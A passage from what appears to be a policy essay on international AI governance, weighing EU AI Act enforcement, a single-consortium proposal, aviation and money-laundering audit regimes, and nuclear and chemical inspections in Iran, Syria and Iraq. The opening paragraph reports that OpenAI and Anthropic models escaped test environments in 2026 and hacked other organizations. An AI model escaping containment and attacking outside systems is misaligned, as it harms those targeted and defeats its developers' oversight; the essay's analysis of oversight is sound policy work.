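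The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organizations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined either company by then.

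These cases may test the limits of the mandate, because some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the escaped models were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If either company challenges that reading, judges will decide how far the Commission's authority extends, as they should under the third position. The drawback is that the Commission may not know for years whether it had the authority to act.

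The AI Office also has limited staff for the job. It employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the strictest rules depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

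The Act has not yet tested the main argument for the third position, which concerns governments protecting themselves. The Commission is investigating companies, and the two facing formal proceedings are American. EU governments lose little by letting the Commission act against foreign companies. A better test would be an order to withdraw a leading European model over the objections of its home government.

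### A single project for advanced AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most extreme version of the third position, in which an international consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member governments would enforce a moratorium on all other such work, share the consortium's benefits and leave companies free to build narrow systems. The paper sets aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what rules would be needed to enforce it.

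A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), describes a consortium with closed facilities, an isolated network and staff with security clearances. A worldwide cap on computation would keep rivals from catching up, so the consortium could study how to control powerful systems without racing anyone. The consortium would do all the work, but political leaders would share in the most important decision, because development would go further only once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe.

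Like Baruch's Authority, MAGIC would make inspection easier, because any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation. It would also put the people who judge the risks at the forefront of the research. But MAGIC would have to displace an existing industry. Several companies already sell frontier AI to the public, whereas when Baruch spoke, only one country had the bomb and no company sold nuclear power.

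### Legitimacy, concentrated power and exit

Under the third position, unelected officials could order a company to withdraw a product that millions of people use. To hold them accountable, defenders propose Majone's remedies of published reasons and judicial review. In the EU, the European Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission. A worldwide AI body would have no parliament above it, so its founders would have to rely much more on a narrow mandate, which is difficult to write for a technology that changes every few months.

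A body strong enough to control a dangerous technology may also become dangerous. Baruch proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would hold them all. But a host government could then seize the plants on its territory, the violation he most needed to punish quickly. MAGIC's closed facilities would instead concentrate the danger, because whoever controlled them would control the most advanced AI in existence. A thief could also take that AI by copying the model's weights, without seizing the building.

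Supporters can avoid much of this danger by giving the body power over other people's models but no models of its own. The Commission regulates AI without developing frontier models. Its evaluators may still obtain a developer's weights, so the July regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

Governments also worry about being outvoted or overruled with no way out. Ten of the twelve governments on the 1946 commission backed the American plan, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in a body with similar members. The usual answer is to let countries leave, as Britain left the EU in 2020. Britain gave up easy access to a large market by leaving, whereas a country that left an AI treaty might gain a lead over those that stayed. Negotiators could reduce the temptation to leave by keeping inspections and training limits in force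 during a long notice period, or by cutting off the departing country's supply of chips, as Belfield's pact would do to countries that broke the rules. However, stricter terms give governments more reason not to join.

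## Fourth position: governments regulate and the body audits them

Under the fourth position, each state licenses and polices the companies on its own territory. The international body never deals with companies directly, but audits each state's regulator against a common standard. If a state fails, other governments decide for themselves whether to keep trading with it. A government might accept these audits even if it would never let an international authority overrule it.

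### The case for auditing regulators

Governments keep their sovereignty. A state that fails the audit still makes its own laws, and every other state still controls access to its own market. A penalty doesn't need a council vote, so no state can veto it, and a large importer can act alone.

This position also protects trade secrets better than site inspections do. An inspector may learn how a laboratory trains its models, whereas an auditor who interviews officials and reads a regulator's files learns much less.

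The weakness is that auditors judge companies' safety only indirectly, through their regulators. A competent regulator can still miss a dangerous product, and the auditors would probably miss it too. The sanction is also commercial, so it works only where other governments can afford to exclude the offender.

### How aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for air travel and has audited its members since 1999. ICAO says it audits the government authority responsible for aviation and does not directly audit the industry. The auditors use a standard list of questions (790 in the edition that applied until 2025) covering eight elements of oversight, from aviation law and staff training to surveillance and the correction of safety problems. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on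 which the auditors find it satisfactory, so 600 out of 750 gives a score of 80 percent.

The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern." It means a state is letting an airline or other operator keep its authorization even though the operator doesn't meet minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk. ICAO sends the technical details to all its members, who decide what to do.

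Governments need no new power to respond. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that established ICAO, a scheduled airline may not fly into a country without that country's permission. The United States decides whose airlines to admit partly through a program it set up in 1992, described in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

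1. A foreign airline applies to fly to the United States or to share flights with an American carrier, and the Department of Transportation asks the FAA about the airline's home regulator.
2. An FAA team, including inspectors and a lawyer, typically spends a week with that regulator and checks it against ICAO's standards.
3. If the regulator falls short, the FAA discusses the faults with it and hears how it plans to correct them.
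4. The FAA publishes a rating. A regulator that fails on even one of the eight elements goes into Category 2. Its country's airlines may keep their existing American services but may not start new ones.

Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996, but the FAA downgraded it after reassessing it in October 2018. Its airlines could continue their existing flights, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

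The FAA applies ICAO's standards but makes its own assessment instead of relying on ICAO's score, and the United States imposes any sanction. The United States can also change the procedure on its own. In 2022 the FAA began letting countries fix problems informally before a downgrade, and two years later it suspended the change, as Aviation Week's *FAA eyes changes foreign civil aviation authority audit program* reports.

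By January 2025, ICAO had audited 187 of its members. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives results for 159 of them, whose average score rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points for the five elements of oversight that a state has to set up, such as laws, agencies and trained staff, but by only 3.7 points for the three that cover its operation (licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues). Governments apparently find it easier to write rules and train inspectors than to make operators fix what the inspectors find. Auditors of AI regulators should probably expect the same pattern.

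Scores fell in 39 of 89 repeat audits, by an average of about 15 points, and rose in the other 50, by an average of about 21. Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, and its figures cannot show how much the audits contributed.

### How the financial task force lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Assessors from other governments evaluate whether each country's laws follow the FATF's 40 recommendations and whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. The plenary, where member governments meet three times a year, decides which countries to list publicly. The "grey list" contains countries that have serious deficiencies but have agreed to fix them by set dates. The "blacklist" contains high-risk countries, and the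 FATF calls on other governments to take extra precautions against them or, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

Iraq and Côte d'Ivoire show how countries get onto and off the grey list. Iraq's evaluation report dates from November 2024. In June 2026 Iraq made a political commitment to reform and accepted an action plan, and the FATF put it on the grey list, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*. The FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024 and concluded in June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were working, and the FATF removed it on October 30, 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

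A grey listing puts pressure on a country mostly because banks and investors decide that the country has become too risky or too expensive to serve. The listing does not oblige anyone to stop doing business there. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' legal duties come from American law, and that the FATF says a listing does not call for extra checks on every customer with a link to the country.

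### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate of that pressure comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the FATF grey-listed a country, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. They measured flows against quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $25 billion a quarter would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows, such as bank loans, each fell by around 3 percent of GDP.

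The researchers used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. The FATF had listed 28 of them. The main difficulty was that a country with weak financial controls may lose investment for reasons other than listing, such as a falling credit rating or a global crisis. The researchers therefore assembled 2,842 candidate control variables and used lasso, a machine learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to predict inflows and once to predict listing, then included all the variables selected in either run in an ordinary regression.

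The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate. Listings made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations. The main result counts a country as listed from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. With one quarter on each side, the estimated fall shrinks to 4.8 percent of GDP, and with four it grows to 8.2 percent. Inflows also tended to recover after the initial drop, but the regression leaves out the four quarters in which that recovery would appear, so it measures the initial drop rather than a lasting effect. One earlier study found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, while another found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments.

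A listing may influence governments even if its actual economic cost is modest, because ministers who fear the harm may act before anyone can measure it. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) notes that businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of economic harm to press governments to comply.

### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to AI by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or AI projects. The organization would check that a state had adopted minimum safety standards in law and that its regulator could enforce them.

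The standards might require each state to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. A licensed data center could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the body to monitor companies on its behalf, which would be a voluntary exception to the rule that the body does not oversee companies directly.

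Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export advanced chips and models to those states.

| | Aviation | Finance | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | ICAO, and separately the FAA | Assessors from other governments | International AI Organization |
| What they assess | The aviation regulator | Laws and their results | AI laws and the regulator |
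| Who applies the sanction | Each government | Mostly banks and investors | Each certified state |
| Usual sanction | No new air services | Less capital, more checks | No AI trade, no chips |

Trager and colleagues would leave the most advanced companies to their home regulators, which could act as a "firewall" for trade secrets. But the organization could not write good standards without knowing something about the latest methods. If a laboratory found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold should fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but explaining why would alert the laboratory's rivals. The home government could recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons, much as governments share intelligence without revealing sources. Trager and colleagues concede that other governments would find an unexplained recommendation less persuasive.

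They also offer a stronger version, in which a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. A failed audit would then lead automatically to exclusion unless governments jointly changed the rules. This keeps governments from leaving enforcement to others, but it removes much of the position's appeal, because an importing state could no longer decide case by case. The certifiers would in effect impose the penalty, as an independent body does under the third position. Trager and colleagues add that if a key market left, other states might follow, and the agreement could revert to its weaker version or collapse.

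*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus about AI's risks and benefits, another would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a third would bring researchers together to work on safety. None of these three would regulate anyone. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

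Ho and colleagues leave open how intrusive that monitoring should be. It could range from relying on governments' own reports, to auditing regulators as ICAO does, to inspecting large data centers. They expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. They also doubt that a broad international organization could write standards fast enough, and suggest that a smaller group of states might have to deal with urgent risks first. But other countries may be harder to recruit once that group has set the rules.

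### The network of testing institutes

Governments have not created either organization. The closest they have come is an international network of government AI testing institutes, launched in November 2024. That year the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, a test that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites. The network has since weakened, with the United States withdrawing from joint testing commitments.

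Even a strong network would do a different job from an auditing body, because the institutes test models and do not audit one another's regulators. No country's access to a market depends on their findings. A certification body could use their methods, but it would still need governments willing to act on its results and a standard for judging regulators.

It would also miss military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that many AI laws exempt defense and national security, where governments often work under unpublished rules. Trager and colleagues exclude military AI because they expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector and think arms control takes longer to negotiate. An auditor could therefore certify a state whose armed forces were training a dangerous model.

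### Who can afford to exclude whom

The aviation system works partly because the United States loses little by refusing new flights from a country like Costa Rica. It also helps that more than one large market enforces ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues point out that China, for example, recognizes foreign flight crews' licenses only if they meet those standards.

The FATF's lists also mostly affect countries that others can avoid without much loss. The grey list had 22 members in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026), and later changes reduced it to 18, none of them among the world's largest economies. The blacklist consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, so their estimate is of little use in predicting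 how a listing would affect a great power.

The FATF does evaluate its most powerful members. It adopted a report on the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. But governments can criticize a powerful state in a report much more easily than they can stop trading with it.

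With AI, the states that most need oversight are the hardest to exclude. Most frontier laboratories are in the United States or China. If European governments decided that American regulation was inadequate, they would have to cut their own companies off from many of the best models. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer could use an uncertified model to help design a car, and a customs officer could not tell by examining the car.

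Defenders reply that governments can withhold chips instead, as they would under Belfield's proposed pact. Ho and colleagues note that a few countries dominate both cloud computing and the chip supply chain, so those exporters could pressure even a state with advanced laboratories.

This reply is strongest against countries that buy their advanced chips abroad and much weaker against the United States, which is one of the main suppliers. Taiwan manufactures the chips that American companies design, and the Netherlands makes equipment essential to producing them, but both rely on American military support and would be reluctant to cut off the United States over a failed audit.

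Chip controls also put pressure on a government to improve its regulation only if doing so would restore its supply of chips. Trager and colleagues note that existing export restrictions also depend on other considerations, often geopolitical, and they expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for access to chips. A government has little reason to admit auditors if it expects its rivals to refuse it chips whatever the auditors find.

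## Do findings change conduct when the investigator cannot act?

Supporters of the first position believe that a credible finding changes conduct even if the investigator cannot punish anyone. The accused government may correct the breach to avoid disgrace or sanctions, and its allies will find it harder to defend once independent inspectors have set out the evidence. Supporters of the third position think this works only when little is at stake. A government that badly wants a weapon can tolerate a critical report, and its allies can protect it from harsher consequences.

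Iran, Syria and Iraq are hard tests of the first position. In Iran and Syria, inspectors reported breaches by governments that had at least one ally with a veto in the Security Council. In Iraq in 2003, they reported finding no active nuclear program, but the governments preparing to invade went ahead.

### Iran before the 2025 strikes

In 2003 IAEA inspectors began to uncover nuclear work that Iran had hidden from them for years. The agency's Board eventually found Iran in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, as Newsday recounts. Russia and China did not use their vetoes, and the Council imposed sanctions the same year. By 2010 it had adopted six resolutions, which among other things required Iran to stop enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran kept enriching, but in 2015 it agreed, in return for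 an end to UN sanctions, to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a weapon.

This history gives the first position some support. The agency could not punish Iran, but governments acted on its findings, and their sanctions probably helped bring Iran to an agreement. But this took nine years and required Russia and China to accept the sanctions.

Inspectors detected uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. According to Newsday, Iran has failed since 2019 to give technically credible answers about where this material came from and where it is now. On June 12, 2025, the Board found that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate with the investigation into these traces amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined.

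The Board's vote probably did not cause the attack, since a bombing campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare. But the attack makes it impossible to know how Iran would have responded to the finding alone. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the vote, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. Iran was therefore expanding its program but still dealing with the inspectors. The bombing stopped the visit, and by September 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

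### Iran after the strikes

Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. Before the attacks, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. If enriched further, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's standard, as Murphy (2026) explains in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms, enough for at least four weapons, remains at one site, but it cannot verify this.

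| Date | What the agency had reported | What the Board decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Iran had hidden nuclear work | Referral to the Security Council | UN sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| June 12, 2025 | Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites | Finding of non-compliance | Israeli and American strikes; Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
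| June 10, 2026 | It had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year | Demand for information and access: 21 for, 3 against, 10 abstaining | No inspections by the Board's next meeting in September |
| September 9, 2026 | Iran had supplied no information on its declared material and allowed no inspections since June | Referral to the Security Council: 23 for, 3 against, 8 abstaining | Inspections at one undamaged power plant |

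The Board passed its June 2026 resolution during a new war that had begun on February 28. American aircraft had struck Iran earlier on the day the resolution passed. About a week later, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Then the fighting resumed. The inspectors' best chance of returning seems to have come from negotiations between the two governments rather than from the Board's demand.

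Russia, China and Niger opposed both 2026 resolutions. Support grew by two votes between June and September, apparently because two governments stopped abstaining. The four sponsors' joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), explained the referral mainly as a step the agency's Statute required. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) added that the Board's credibility depended on it. Neither statement predicted that the referral would make Iran open its sites.

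Russia's UN ambassador responded the next day that Moscow would not allow new sanctions "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On September 17, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the existing sanctions. Eleven of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it and two abstained, according to Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). When the Council discussed the referral on October 27, Russia disputed the legality of the meeting and China criticized American policy.

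The agency has regained very little access. Its inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant in September, and Grossi told the Board in November that they had made no other inspections that quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi has proposed that Iran take gradual steps to let inspectors return. On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

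The Iranian case is also a problem for the third position. Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions in September 2025. But the committee that oversees the sanctions did not meet in its first year because the two countries consider them invalid, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Even if the IAEA could have ordered sanctions itself, it would have needed the same governments to carry them out.

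### Was the process political?

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution a "political tool", according to Gulf News. In November he argued that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

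The charge is strongest against the governments on the Board. The sponsors acknowledged that the Board had delayed a mandatory report for more than a year to give Iran more chances to cooperate, so they had timed it for diplomatic reasons. The United States, one of the sponsors, had also bombed the sites it wanted Iran to open. Iran's allies made political choices too. Russia promised to block sanctions before anyone had proposed new ones in response to the referral.

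Iran's objection is much weaker against the evidence of a breach. Inspectors detected the uranium traces and spent years asking about them before the war began. Iran has accused the agency of unprofessional and politically influenced reporting, but its main complaints in 2026 were about the attacks, and those cannot explain why it had failed to account for the traces in earlier years.

The dispute over access is harder to judge. Najafi says that the attacks destroyed the basis for normal inspections. The agency accepts that they created an unprecedented situation, but says that no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from returning. An American diplomat pointed out that the agency's inspectors have worked throughout the war in Ukraine. But Iran may have another reason for refusing, since telling inspectors where the uranium is could tell its enemies where to bomb. The agency has concluded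 only that it cannot rule out that Iran diverted the uranium to a weapon, and this would be true whether Iran was building a bomb or hiding the uranium from attack.

An AI treaty that allowed military strikes, as the MIRI draft does, could create the same problem. A government that feared such an attack would have good reason to hide a data center from inspectors who report to its rivals, even if it was using the chips lawfully.

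### Syria under Assad

In 2013, Western governments threatened to strike Syria after a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid the strikes. It agreed under American and Russian pressure to join the OPCW and give up its declared arsenal, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of that arsenal, but military pressure had not made Syria give up its whole program. Assad had hidden part of it and went on using chemical weapons.

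The UN and the OPCW then ran a joint investigation into who was responsible for attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate, which ended in November 2017. The following June, the OPCW's members voted to have their secretariat identify the perpetrators, and Russia had no veto there. The secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. Its mandate covered about 33 incidents, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*.

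The team could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and Assad's government refused to cooperate, but the team still reached detailed conclusions. In its first report, in April 2020, it used interviews, flight data and the chemical signature of the sarin to conclude that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, dropping sarin twice and chlorine once, on a hospital. In January 2023 the team concluded that at least one Syrian helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name (OPCW (2023)).

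In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose its remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In April 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's right to vote, stand for the council and hold office. Syria could still attend meetings, and all its obligations remained in force.

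None of the team's five reports concerns an attack after April 2018. The team named no one until 2020, so its findings cannot explain a halt in 2018. The vote to create the team may have deterred Assad, but so may the American, British and French missile strikes of April 2018. His government was also winning the civil war and had less need of chemical weapons. Assad did not hand over the hidden stocks even after the reports and the suspension.

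### Syria after Assad

Syria's conduct changed quickly after Assad fled on December 8, 2024. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and from March its teams visited declared and suspected sites, took samples and interviewed former weapons experts. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the new government has turned over more than 100,000 documents on the old program. In June 2026 it amended the 2013 declaration to add facilities, materials and munitions that Assad had left out, which confirmed what OPCW staff had been telling governments for years.

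The attribution team also gained full access to Syria for the first time. OPCW (2026), the team's fifth report, concerns a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder. The team notes that it has no authority to make a final finding that Syria broke the convention; that decision remains with the organization's member governments.

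Those governments later relaxed their own condition for restoring Syria's rights. In 2021 they had suspended the rights until the Director-General confirmed that Syria had completed every measure demanded in 2020. In November 2025 they let the council restore the rights after taking "any progress made" into account, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The council did so by consensus on July 9, 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues that staff had raised about Syria's declaration were still unresolved. In August Syria destroyed 42 aerial bombs that Assad had never declared, and inspectors verified the destruction, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

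Syria began to cooperate because its government changed, not because of a finding. The earlier work was still useful, because the new leaders inherited a list of specific problems to fix and a suspension they could end by cooperating. The team also passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases against those responsible. Findings can therefore affect conduct years later, under a government that wants to comply. That would help little in a dispute over AI if the danger lay in what a laboratory might do within the next month.

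A more powerful OPCW probably would not have changed Assad's mind either. He kept hidden weapons through missile strikes and years of civil war, and an order from an international official would have added little pressure unless other governments were prepared to enforce it.

### Iraq in 2003

In Iraq, the inspectors' findings favored the accused state. The Security Council had sent inspectors back in November 2002 with broad rights of access. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that the agency had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was more cautious. His team had found no stockpiles, but Iraq had not accounted for everything it once had, and he wanted several more months to inspect. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on March 20. A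 later American-led search found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

The invading governments would not accept uncertainty that the inspectors thought they could reduce with more time. Inspectors can confirm that a weapon exists by finding it, but if they find nothing, a government that distrusts the accused country can always argue that they have not looked in the right place. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty showing that a country had no secret training run.

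The inspections did influence conduct in two smaller ways. Inspectors determined that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the Council's 150-kilometer range limit, and Iraq began destroying them under supervision in March. Iraq was probably responding more to the invasion force gathering on its borders than to the finding, but the finding identified what it had to destroy. The inspectors' reports also gave undecided Council members a reason to refuse to authorize the war. The United States and Britain dropped their draft resolution and invaded without authorization.

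An inspectorate with the power to issue binding decisions could have declared Iraq compliant, but it could not have stopped an army. Iran, Syria and Iraq are therefore weaker evidence about the third position's best case, in which a regulator backed by courts and police acts against a company. An AI laboratory has no army, and its own government can close it. If that government trusts the international body, it may act on the body's findings even when they carry no penalty. If the government sees the laboratory as a military asset, the case will be more like Iran's.

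### What the hard cases leave out

Disputes reach a vote mostly when earlier efforts have failed. Suppose inspectors find problems in 100 countries, and 94 governments fix them after a private warning. The Board votes on the other six, none of which complies. A historian who studied only the votes would conclude that findings never change conduct, although 94 of the 100 did. The Board's actual record is also short, with only six findings of non-compliance by 2022.

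Even those six were not all acts of defiance. Libya had already announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program when the Board found it in breach in 2004. The votes also leave out any government that decided against a secret program because inspectors might discover it.

But quiet compliance can make findings look more powerful than they are. Many of the 94 governments in the example might have made bookkeeping mistakes that they were happy to correct. If only the other six wanted a weapon, the inspectors would not have changed any government's mind about seeking one. The same caution applies to the OPCW's best-known success. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared (OPCW (2024)), but those governments had already made the hardest decision when they declared their weapons and agreed to destroy them.

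The three cases are therefore good evidence that findings alone rarely change the conduct of a determined government with a powerful protector, or stop a powerful government that has decided on war. They cannot show how often findings work in general. Nor can they show that the investigators failed because they lacked power, since binding sanctions and military attacks did not produce full compliance in Iran or Syria either.

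### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a complete list of the problems that inspectors had raised with governments, including those that never reached a council. For each problem, researchers would need to know how serious it was, what the government would have had to give up to fix it, when inspectors raised it and whether the government then changed its conduct. If governments regularly gave up valuable projects after a private warning, with no sanctions in prospect, the first position would be much stronger. If they fixed only mistakes that required little sacrifice, the third position's supporters would be right about the cases that matter. Much of this information is confidential, so the agencies would have to release it or let researchers study it under restrictions.

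Government archives could help separate the effect of findings from the effect of threats. The documents Syria has handed over might show whether Assad's officials discussed the attribution team when deciding whether to use chemical weapons. A record of them calling off an attack for fear of exposure would be direct evidence of deterrence, which the public record cannot provide. If the documents showed that officials worried about missile strikes but not about investigators, that would count against the first position.

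Neither source of evidence would show whether investigators are more effective when they can impose penalties. Testing that requires cases that differ only in the investigator's powers. The financial task force's public lists don't provide such a comparison, because banks and investors punish the listed countries.

AI regulation may provide a better test of whether findings alone change conduct. British government testers examine models with the developers' consent and cannot fine anyone, whereas the European Commission can order changes and impose fines. Researchers could compare how often and how quickly the same laboratory fixed flaws of similar severity reported by each body. The threat of a Commission fine might also make a laboratory take a British warning more seriously, so the fairest test would use flaws that British testers reported before August 2026, when the Commission began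 enforcing its rules. Even then, developers may already have been preparing for those rules.

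## What do governments do with the final vote?

Governments can use the final vote to correct the staff's mistakes or to protect themselves and their allies from accurate findings, or they may hardly use it. If they mostly correct errors, the first position is right to leave decisions with them. If they mostly shield one another, the case for the third position is stronger. If they seldom vote against the staff, the outcome depends largely on what happens by default, which is the main issue in the second position.

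Arms control bodies vote too rarely to provide much evidence of how governments use the final vote. The European Union provides far more, because committees of member-state representatives vote on the Commission's measures about 2,000 times a year.

### How the EU's committees work

EU laws often leave the Commission to settle the details, such as which pesticides farmers may use. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) sets out how governments supervise this work. The Commission submits each draft to a committee of officials from the member states, chaired by a Commission official who has no vote. One such committee gave its opinion on the July 2026 procedures for AI models.

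Under the advisory procedure, the committee gives an opinion, by simple majority if it votes. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of this opinion but makes its own decision. The examination procedure, which covers more important matters such as health, safety and trade, lets governments block a draft. It requires a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, according to Agence Europe's *Reauthorisation of glyphosate, EU countries invited to vote again in November*. Approving and rejecting a draft both require this majority, so a vote can easily do neither, a result the Commission calls "no opinion."

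If the committee rejects a draft, or if a "no opinion" result blocks it, the Commission can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee. The appeal committee also consists of government representatives, often more senior ones, and uses the same qualified majority.

| Result of the vote | First committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for | Commission must adopt the draft | Commission must adopt the draft |
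| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt it | Commission may not adopt it |
| Neither, on health or safety | Commission may not adopt it | Commission may adopt it |
| Neither, on most other subjects | Commission may adopt it, unless a simple majority of members opposes it | Commission may adopt it |

On health and safety, a draft therefore needs enough votes in favor to pass the first committee, but the appeal committee blocks it only if enough countries vote against it. A draft that fails in the first committee for lack of support can get through on appeal without gaining any votes. Rejecting it on appeal takes 15 countries, so it can't be rejected if any 13 abstain or vote in favor.

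Some EU laws also let the Commission adopt urgent measures before any vote. It must submit each measure to the committee within 14 days and, under the examination procedure, repeal it at once if a qualified majority objects. Otherwise the measure can normally last up to six months. This gives the Commission more power than the MIRI draft would give its Director-General, whose emergency limits would lapse after thirty days without approval.

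### One rejection in a year

In 2023 the committees delivered 2,039 opinions, according to the European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024). More than 97 percent were positive. In 31 cases there was no qualified majority either way, and governments rejected only one draft, about labels for two novel food ingredients. The Commission withdrew it.

These figures could mean that governments pay little attention. In 2023, committees completed 1,242 written procedures and held 650 meetings. In a written procedure, a government that neither objects nor explicitly abstains before the deadline counts as agreeing. Some of the positive opinions therefore came from governments not responding rather than from active support, although any government can ask for a meeting instead.

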